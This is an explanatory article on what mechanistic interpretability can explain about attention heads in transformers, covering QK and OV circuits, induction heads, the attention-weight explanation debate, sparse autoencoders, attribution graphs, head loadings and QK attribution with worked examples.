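# What mechanistic interpretability can and cannot explain about attention in transformer models

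## How an attention head works and what there is to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by studying its weights and internal activity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer's two main working parts are multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position of a text separately, and attention heads, which move information from one position to another. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public browser that covers more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models.

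### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the model looks up a vector called its embedding, which contains a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at each position into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

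Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes stays available to all the later ones unless some component writes the negative of it. The stream is crowded, though. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many MLP neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

A model with no attention could predict each next token only from the current one. It could learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Attention layers let a model use the rest of the text. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so it is reasonable to study one head at a time. The original description of the transformer obscures this sum because it stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one big matrix. But that matrix splits into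 one block per head, and multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same output.

### What a head computes

Take a head at query position $i$, where $x_i$ is the residual stream. The head can read from position $i$ itself and from every earlier position $j$. It has three matrices for reading, which produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

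These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers, a length written $d_{\text{head}}$. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that are positive and sum to one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The square root is there for the sake of training, since very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. Elhage and colleagues drop it from their formulas, and it changes nothing of interest below. Finally the head mixes the values according to the weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ turns the mixture into a vector the size of the residual stream:

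$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

As a small example, suppose a head uses vectors of only two numbers, and leave out the square root. The query is $(1, 1)$ and the keys at three positions are $(2, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$. The dot products give scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80, and dividing by that total gives attention weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The first position's score is two points higher than the second's, which makes its weight about seven times as large. Because the weights must sum to one, raising any one score lowers the weight at every other position.

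Now let the values at the three positions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(4, 4)$. The mixture is

$$0.84\,(1,0) + 0.11\,(0,2) + 0.04\,(4,4) \approx (1.01,\ 0.40)$$

If the residual stream has four dimensions and $W_O$ sends the first number to dimension one and the second to dimension three, the head adds $(1.01, 0, 0.40, 0)$ to the stream at the query position. The third position got 4% of the attention, but its contribution has a length of 0.24, slightly more than the 0.23 from the position with 11%, because the third position's value vector is longer.

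### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps, and substitution removes them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices act only in pairs. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head moves from those positions. Both are large square matrices of low rank. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a head can use at most 64 independent directions of it.

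Researchers can separate the two circuits by running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so the hard, nonlinear part of attention is all in the QK circuit.

The split between the QK and OV circuits also limits what a head can learn. In a one-layer model, a head can learn that after "keep", a later "in" should lead to "mind" and a later "at" should lead to "bay". The QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit relates all three words, so a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found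 such errors when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The formulas are exact, but they don't specify what the vectors represent. To say that a head attends to names, we need to know which part of the vector represents "this is a name". Interpretability researchers mostly assume that models represent such properties as directions, called features, and that the stream at any position is approximately a sum of a few of them. Because only a few features are active at once, a model can have many more features than its stream has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it is why we can't read properties from the individual dimensions of the stream.

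A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to find the directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $a_f$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the few that remain:

$$x = \sum_f a_f\, d_f + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A person or another model labels the feature after looking at the texts where it is most active. The method has scaled well past toy models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists, for May 2024, the extraction of a large number of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet. However, training rewards a good reconstruction from few features, which does not guarantee that the model computes with these directions. The part of the vector left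 in $\varepsilon$ also has no label.

A transcoder has the same sparse middle, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can therefore put it in the MLP's place and follow the computation from feature to feature. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that transcoders read and write at a single position. Any influence between features at different positions has to travel through attention heads, which transcoders don't explain.

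### Composition and the induction head

An attention head can use the output of heads in earlier layers, because it reads the residual stream they have written to. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and sort it by where the earlier head's output enters the later head. In K-composition the output enters the keys, and in Q-composition it enters the queries. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition the output enters the values, which changes what information the later head moves. A V-composed pair behaves like one extra head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Q- and K-composition have no equally simple description.

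The textbook example of K-composition is induction, the mechanism by which a model repeats a sequence it has seen earlier in the same text. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and, some sentences later, gets to "Aunt" again. The mechanism takes two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends one position back and writes into the stream at "Sally" a vector that marks the preceding token as "Aunt".
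2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Aunt" has a query that matches this mark. It attends to "Sally", copies what it finds there, and so raises the logit for "Sally" as the next token.

The algebra is short. Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$. If the previous-token head attends entirely to the position before, the stream at $j$ becomes $e_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_{j-1}$. The induction head's score, without the scaling and without anything that earlier heads added on the query side, is then

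$$e_i^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, e_j \;+\; e_i^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

The second term compares the current token with the token just before the one the head might attend to. If the product of the two matrices gives high values when these tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restated this in terms of features. For a feature X, the previous-token head turns X into prev(X), the induction head's QK circuit pairs X in the query with prev(X) in the key, and its OV circuit turns X into say(X), a feature that pushes the model to output X.

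The evidence for this mechanism in small models is good. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow which was no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The matrix products also had strongly positive eigenvalues, as matching and copying operations should. The mechanism can be more complicated than the two-step account, though. After publication, the team found a bug in the code behind one diagram, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, that match on rhyme or meaning instead of the exact token, although in the rhyme case they traced, the head still copied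 literally, as in the textbook version.

### What an explanation has to answer

Induction also shows how much there is to explain about a single head on a single prompt. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the "Aunt Sally" text, and it completed the second "Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier method of theirs had traced that output to the first "Sally" token, which means only that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". They call this "not a useful explanation". Explaining why the head attended to that token rather than another requires looking at the QK circuit and at what the residual stream contained at both positions.

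The OV circuit determines what information the head moves, which is a separate question from where the head attends. The residual stream at "Sally" holds many pieces of information, including that the token is a name, that it follows "Aunt", and perhaps that the passage is about a family. The head moves only some of them.

The weights inside a head also can't show what the rest of the model uses the information it moves for. The previous-token head is the clearest example. Taken alone, it seems only to attend one step back and copy. It matters for induction because a later head uses the copied vector as a key. Someone who examined only the previous-token head's attention pattern and its effect on the logits would miss this role.

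### Why attention weights are not enough

For some years many researchers treated attention weights as explanations, usually by colouring the words of a text according to their weight. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their models were mostly text classifiers and question answerers built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. They first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that word. The average rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation, was 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they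 often found them. In one negative review, moving the model's attention from "waste" to "was" gave the same prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) similarly altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of the importance of inputs.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from its parameters, but Jain and Wallace had instead set them by hand for each text. With 179 words in an average film review and only one number to predict, some other set of weights was bound to give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to reproduce the original predictions using different attention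 weights. They succeeded, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's score of 0.905 on the F1 measure of accuracy with very different attention. But a simpler network that processed each word in isolation scored only 0.700 with that model's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original's and 0.863 with equal weights for every word. The original's learned weights therefore did contain information about which words matter.

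Their distinction between two senses of "explanation" has outlasted the experiments. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, and a faithful one describes what the model in fact computed. Attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. The critics had the stronger case on faithfulness, since even the fairer test produced models with the same predictions and different attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, still gives as the basic objection that a model's output does not uniquely determine its attention weights.

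It is less clear how much of this applies to transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) noted that the debate was mostly about classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many heads in many layers. But one finding carries over well. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that kept the words separate, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM had lowered the correlation by mixing information from the whole text into every position, so that a weight on the position of "waste" is not a weight on the word "waste". Transformers also mix information across positions, starting in the first attention layer.

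An attention weight alone does not show how much a head moves, because it does not reflect the size of the vector it multiplies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector. When no token matches, a head often puts most of its weight on a default token whose value vector tends to be small, so even a weight near one may contribute almost nothing. The length of the weighted vector still does not show what the vector contains or why the head attended to that token.

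Luger and colleagues describe a case in which the tokens are badly misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The head was responding to Zambia features at "a" rather than to the word itself. An earlier head had written those features into the stream there after attending from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. This is another example of K-composition, but the attention map shows only a strong link between two unrelated words.

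Most researchers now use attention patterns as a source of hypotheses. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe the settled practice as forming a hypothesis from the pattern, then testing it by changing the head and observing the effect on the output. A hypothesis that passes this test may still hold only for the prompt tested, because a polysemantic head does several unrelated jobs and because models may spread one job over several heads. The latter is called attention superposition, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues set out to study in *Progress on Attention*. Forming a hypothesis from a pattern is also hard, because an attention score is a single number that doesn't show which properties of the two tokens produced the match, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive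 Covariances*.

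## Tracing what a head carries from one token to another

What a head carries is easier to explain than why it attends where it does. Once we hold the attention pattern fixed, a head's output at position $i$ is a sum of the vectors $W_{OV}\, x_j$ with constant weights $A_{ij}$, which makes the head a linear map. Doubling a vector in the stream at position $j$ doubles what the head carries from it, and if the stream is a sum of features, the head's output is a sum of what it carries from each one. A feature $f$ at position $j$, with activation $a_f$ and direction $d_f$, adds exactly $A_{ij}\, a_f\, W_{OV} d_f$ to the stream at $i$. To see how much of that reaches a later feature $g$, take the dot product with $e_g$, the direction that $g$'s encoder reads:

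$$A_{ij}\; a_f\; e_g^\top W_{OV}\, d_f$$

*Circuit Insights* (2025), a paper on labelling features automatically, calculates the contribution of one token through one head by replacing $a_f d_f$ with the whole stream $x_j$ in the same product.

Before a head reads the stream, the model rescales it by a factor that depends on the stream itself, so researchers also freeze this normalization factor, treating it as a constant.

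### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used this linearity to follow features through a whole model. For one prompt at a time, they run the model and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors it produced. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then add an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, so the modified model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

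The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} e_t^\top J_\ell\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

$d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction that the source feature writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ maps a vector at the source's position in that layer to the target's position in the target's layer, through every frozen head in between. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation threshold.

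In one of their examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" contribute to features that promote the first letter of each word, and these contribute to a "say DAG" feature. The edges from a word to its letter connect different token positions, so attention heads must carry them, and the graph shows which information went where. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

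The exact match with the original output holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the model computes with these features. Without the error terms and the freezing, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model led to the same next token on only half of the test prompts. A better test is to change some features and compare the effects with those the graph implies. In their experiments, the predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

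Frozen attention is still the usual choice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the direct effects computed this way as exact, but notes that they omit a feature's influence on attention patterns. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also treats attention as a constant. The graphs also have limits unrelated to attention. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath with colleagues from several laboratories, describes them as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. In many graphs, so much of the input comes from unlabelled error terms that the trace stops there.

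### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

An attribution graph of this kind has no nodes for attention, so its edges pass through heads without showing what the attention layers computed. An obvious remedy is to give attention layers their own features.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by training SAEs on the mixtures of values that a layer's heads produce. They joined the mixtures $r^1, r^2, \dots$ from all the heads in a layer into one long vector, before the output matrix $W_O$, and trained a single SAE on it. Training on all the heads together lets the SAE find features that several heads write jointly. Stopping before $W_O$ keeps each head's numbers in a separate block, so the feature's encoder direction also splits into blocks $w^1, w^2, \dots$. Leaving out the constant, the input to a feature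 at position $i$ is then

$$\sum_h w^h \cdot r_i^h \;=\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\; w^h \cdot v_j^h$$

Each term belongs to one head and one source token. If a feature is active on a prompt, a researcher can see which head made it active and which earlier token the information came from. The decoder direction also splits into one block per head, and the relative length of each block gives a rough, prompt-independent measure of how strongly that head writes the feature.

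Most of the work was on GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. On average, 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing the real vector with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, where 0% would be as bad as deleting the layer's output. The team sampled 30 features per layer and judged about 80% of them interpretable. The one layer they tried in the larger Gemma-2B did worse, with 90 active features, 75% of the benefit preserved and 66% of sampled features interpretable.

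Many features fell into three families: induction, local context and high-level context. Each induction feature predicts one particular token. For instance, a "board" feature is active on the second "black" in a passage that has already mentioned a "blackboard". Local context features track details such as whether a token is inside a question, and high-level context features track the subject of a text, such as pets.

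Kissane and colleagues also used the features to study the heads themselves. For each of the 144 heads, they looked at the ten features most closely tied to it. In only 14 heads were all ten closely related, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. This estimate relies on human inspection, and ten features may be too few to reveal a theme. They also tested whether one head does more than one job without using the SAE. Removing that head hurt performance on two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses, more than removing any other head in its layer.

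They also made progress on why models have so many induction heads. Two heads in the same layer looked redundant, but the top SAE features of one were active mostly when at least two preceding tokens matched an earlier passage. The researchers then changed one token in real examples of these longer matches, so that only a single token still matched. The first head's average attention to the token that induction predicts fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still averaged 0.43. This experiment did not depend on the SAE, and it confirmed the difference that the SAE features had suggested. The researchers used the same approach to identify a signal in a known circuit for choosing between two names.

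By April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had added attention-output features to attribution graphs and found them "moderately useful", but less so than they had expected. The features tied a piece of attention computation to a particular layer and position, but they often resembled features already in the graph, or a researcher could have guessed them. The heads behind a feature also vary from prompt to prompt, and the feature activates only at the position that receives the information, not at the one that sends it. The team therefore preferred multi-token transcoders, which learn the movement of information together with its content, although attention-output SAEs are easier to train. Neither method explains how attention patterns form, a limitation Kissane and colleagues had already acknowledged in their own method.

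### Why so many attention features are dead

SAEs trained on attention outputs also waste much of their capacity on dead features, which never become active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the problem to the attention outputs themselves. These use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The paper found the same gap in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

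Their measure is the effective rank. They collect ten million output vectors and compute the singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They then turn these into shares and take the exponential of the entropy:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_m \sigma_m}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.38, because the second direction is hardly used. Measuring the effect on the model's predictions supports a similar conclusion. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 39% of the directions in the attention output recovered over 99% of its benefit, while the MLP output needed 95% of its directions to reach the same level.

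Wang and colleagues' analysis attributes much of the compression to the output matrix $W_O$. Each head writes into its own small subspace, and if these subspaces overlap, together they cover less than the full space. The paper offers this as an intuitive explanation, while the ICML 2026 abstract, also titled *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, gives overlap between heads as the cause.

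Attention SAEs can end up with dead features because they usually start from random directions, many of which point largely into dimensions that the attention output barely uses. Across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations with the lowest effective rank had the most dead features. These included the MLP outputs of the last two layers, so the effect does not seem specific to attention. When Wang and colleagues projected the starting directions onto the part of the space that the outputs do use, the number of dead features dropped quickly. In an SAE with a million features, the share of dead ones fell from 87% to below 1%, but this result also relied on a different optimizer, so the new starting directions do not account for the whole drop.

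Better starting directions reduce the compute needed to scale up attention-output SAEs, but they don't reduce the overlap between heads. Where heads overlap, a vector's direction in the residual stream isn't enough to identify the head that wrote it.

### Head loadings

To find out which heads carried a connection between two features, we have to split the connection itself. Kamath and colleagues do this for features in adjacent layers. Let the source feature be $s$ at position $j$ and the target feature $t$ at position $i$. The loading of head $h$ on the edge between them is

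$$L_h = a_s\; a_t\; \big(d_t^\top\, W_{OV}^h\, d_s\big)\; A_{ij}^h$$

The activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ measure how strongly the two features are present on this prompt. The factor in brackets measures how much the head's OV circuit turns the source's direction into the target's. It depends only on the head's weights and the two directions, so it is the same on every prompt. The attention weight $A_{ij}^h$ measures how much the head attended from the target's position to the source's. A head has a large loading only if its OV circuit turns the source's direction into the target's and it attends to the source's position.

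Suppose the source has an activation of 4 and the target 3, and that the layer has three heads:

| Head | OV factor | Attention weight | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 4.80 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.54 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.60 | 4 × 3 × (−0.1) × 0.60 = −0.72 |

The attention part of the edge is the sum, 4.62, and head A contributed nearly all of it. Head B has the most suitable OV circuit for this connection but hardly attended to the source. Head C attended to the source strongly, but what it moved worked slightly against the target.

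Sometimes the choice of head distinguishes one answer from another. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in one prompt whether the color of a banana is yellow, and in another whether it is red. The model answered "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. The researchers traced the "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received their input from features on the word "banana", but the differences between those inputs did not explain the different answers. The head loadings differed clearly, with one set of heads carrying the connection in the yellow prompt and another set in the red one.

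### Counting paths and inserting checkpoints

The formula for head loadings assumes that only one attention layer lies between the two features. In a transcoder-based graph there may be many, and information can go through a chain of heads. Take two layers with one head each, and write $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the linear maps that the heads apply with their patterns frozen. Since each layer adds its output to the stream, the combined map is

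$$(1 + M_2)(1 + M_1) = 1 + M_1 + M_2 + M_2 M_1$$

There are four paths: one that skips both heads, two that use a single head, and one that passes through both. The last corresponds to the product $M_2 M_1$ and is called V-composition. With $H$ heads in each layer and $L$ layers, a path has $H + 1$ options at every layer, which makes $(H+1)^L$ sequences. With 12 heads per layer, there are 169 sequences over two layers and about 138 billion over ten. Each sequence can also pass through different tokens, which multiplies the count further.

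The total still takes little compute, because one backward pass through the model multiplies the layers together without listing the paths. Ameisen and colleagues can therefore give the weight of an edge but not break it down by path.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, get part of the breakdown by subtraction. They compute an edge with and without one head blocked, and take the difference as that head's contribution. In the two-layer example, the first head gets $M_1 + M_2M_1$ and the second gets $M_2 + M_2M_1$. Both contributions include the chain $M_2M_1$, so they need not add up to the edge. The method is also slow in an ordinary model, taking several hours per graph on GPT-2, and it may attribute an edge to many heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues needed more than forty heads to account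 for 80% of the connection between "large" and the output "small".

Kamath and colleagues instead cut the chains. If every path has to pass through a feature after each attention layer, no edge can span more than one head in sequence, and the loading formula applies. They tried three kinds of checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Attribution through MLPs | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders in place of attention layers | Linear | Builds up from layer to layer |
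| SAEs on attention outputs, alongside transcoders for the MLPs | Linear | Builds up from layer to layer |
| SAEs on the residual stream at every layer | Not linear, so it relies on gradients | Lower overall |

Both methods that rebuild the output of each attention layer leave errors in the residual stream, and these accumulate until the error terms dominate the graph. An SAE on the residual stream avoids this accumulation by rebuilding the whole stream at every layer. Kamath and colleagues chose this option, but it gives up the main advantage of transcoders because an MLP now sits between features in adjacent layers. A gradient through an MLP describes only small changes around the current prompt, so the resulting edge may be hard to interpret or may not hold for a slightly different text.

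The choice can still change. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that draws graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with sparse attention units as separate nodes alongside the transcoder features. In any checkpoint, several heads in the same layer can still share an edge.

### What a frozen pattern hides

Head loadings show which heads carried a connection, but they take the attention weight as given. The omission is easy to see if we ask how a head's output responds to a small change in the stream:

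$$\Delta h_i \approx \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \Delta x_j \;+\; \sum_{j \le i} \Delta A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The first sum is the change in what the head carries from the tokens it already attends to, and the second is the effect of a change in where it attends. A graph with frozen attention patterns includes only the first sum.

For some prompts, the interesting computation is in the second sum. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Their graph linked the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the prompt and to a feature on the tokens after it. The graph omitted the computation that identified 1945 as correct, because that computation affected the answer by directing attention to option B. The researchers found many such cases and call their graphs "essentially useless" for them.

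The same thing happens with "Aunt Sally". Head loadings let us identify the heads that copied "Sally", but the first "Aunt" affects the answer mainly through those heads' attention weights. The weights are constants in the graph, so no edge represents the effect of "Aunt" on which token the heads attend to.

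## Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

To explain why a head attended to "Sally", we have to break down the attention score rather than the attention weight. The weight is hard to split into parts because the softmax makes it depend on every position. The score depends on only two vectors, the residual streams at the query and key positions, and it is linear in each. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each vector. Kamath and colleagues call this sum QK attribution.

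### Multiplying out the score

An SAE on the residual stream gives a sum of features, a constant and an error at each of the two positions:

$$x_i = \sum_f a_f^{(i)} d_f + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_g a_g^{(j)} d_g + b + \varepsilon_j$$

The directions and the constant $b$, which is called the bias, are the same at both positions. The activations and the errors differ. Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

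$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f^{(i)} a_g^{(j)}\, w_{fg} \;+\; \sum_f a_f^{(i)}\, w_{fb} \;+\; \sum_g a_g^{(j)}\, w_{bg} \;+\; w_{bb} \;+\; e_{ij}$$

The pairwise weight $w_{fg} = d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ measures how well feature $f$ in the query matches feature $g$ in the key, according to this head. The weights $w_{fb}$, $w_{bg}$ and $w_{bb}$ have the bias in place of one or both features. Everything that involves an error goes into the last term:

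$$e_{ij} = \frac{\varepsilon_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + (x_i - \varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) write out the first four groups and leave out the errors. Kamath and colleagues keep the errors, so their terms add up to the score exactly. The last step is to sort the terms by size and put the feature labels next to them.

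As in attribution graphs, we record the normalization factor at each position and treat it as a constant, so we can normalize each feature direction separately. If the normalization layer also adds a constant, we include that constant in the bias. The sum is still exact for this prompt, but the pairwise weights now include two scaling factors that vary between texts.

Liu and Deng read the weights without running the model on any text, so they have no recorded normalization factors and normalize each feature direction by itself. Across 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B, the resulting ranking of features agreed well with a ranking made without normalization, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the layer. This is reassuring about the order of the features, but neither ranking uses the normalization that the model applies to the full stream.

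Several groups had tried this decomposition in 2024. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, multiplied out attention scores in GPT-2 Small. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* described dictionaries trained for this decomposition, and Kissane and colleagues included a similar analysis in their study of attention outputs. Kamath and colleagues added head loadings, a systematic way to choose which heads to examine.

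### A worked example

Suppose two features are active at the query position, A with strength 2 and B with strength 1, and two at the key position, C with strength 3 and D with strength 1. The head's pairwise weights are 0.5 for A with C, 0 for A with D, 0.1 for B with C, and −1 for B with D. We leave out bias and error for now.

| | C (strength 3) | D (strength 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (strength 2)** | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 3 |
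| **B (strength 1)** | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1 | −0.7 |
| **Total** | 3.3 | −1 | 2.3 |

The match between A and C contributes more than the total score of 2.3, but B and D lower the score when they occur together. A and D are both present, but the head does not relate them. The weight between B and D is the largest in magnitude, but their term is only a third as large as the A and C term because B and D are both weak here.

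The softmax takes the exponential of the score, so each term multiplies this position's unnormalized attention weight by the exponential of that term. A term of 3 multiplies the weight by about 20, a term of 0.3 by 1.35, and a term of −1 by 0.37.

A feature's row or column total is the amount the score would fall if we removed that feature. Removing A lowers the score by 3, and removing C lowers it by 3.3. Removing both lowers it by only 3.3, not 6.3, because both totals include the term of 3 that A and C share. So it makes no sense to ask how much of that shared 3 belongs to A and how much to C. The effects of strengthening features don't simply add up either. Doubling A doubles the top row, but doubling both A and C raises their shared term from 3 to 12.

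### Two matches behind "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of the second "Aunt" with "Sally" involves both attention steps of induction, and each has its own scores to explain.

For the copying step, Kamath and colleagues traced the output "Sally" back to "Sally" features on the earlier token. A small set of heads carried these connections. The largest terms in their attention scores suggested that the heads combine two matches, a general one for any name and a narrower one for the names of aunts and uncles.

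The team then tested the narrower match by turning down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. Those heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. On this prompt, the general match for names was not enough to keep induction going.

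Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head makes up for it. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, they had to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. A QK attribution for one head can therefore correctly describe a match that the model could do without.

For the earlier step, the team looked at all the connections between the first "Aunt" and the first "Sally". Most of the many connections linked an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt". The same few heads carried nearly all the strong connections. These heads' attention scores came mostly from pairing "first name" features in the query with "title preceding name" features in the key, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

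The match here depends on content, since a first name in the query matches a title in the key, whereas the textbook previous-token head attends one position back whatever the words are. If a text mentions both Aunt Sally and Mr. Jones, both titles match equally well, so something else has to favour the nearer one. Kamath and colleagues expect that position matters here but left it out of the analysis. In models with rotary position encoding, part of the effect of position isn't in the residual stream, so features can't capture it.

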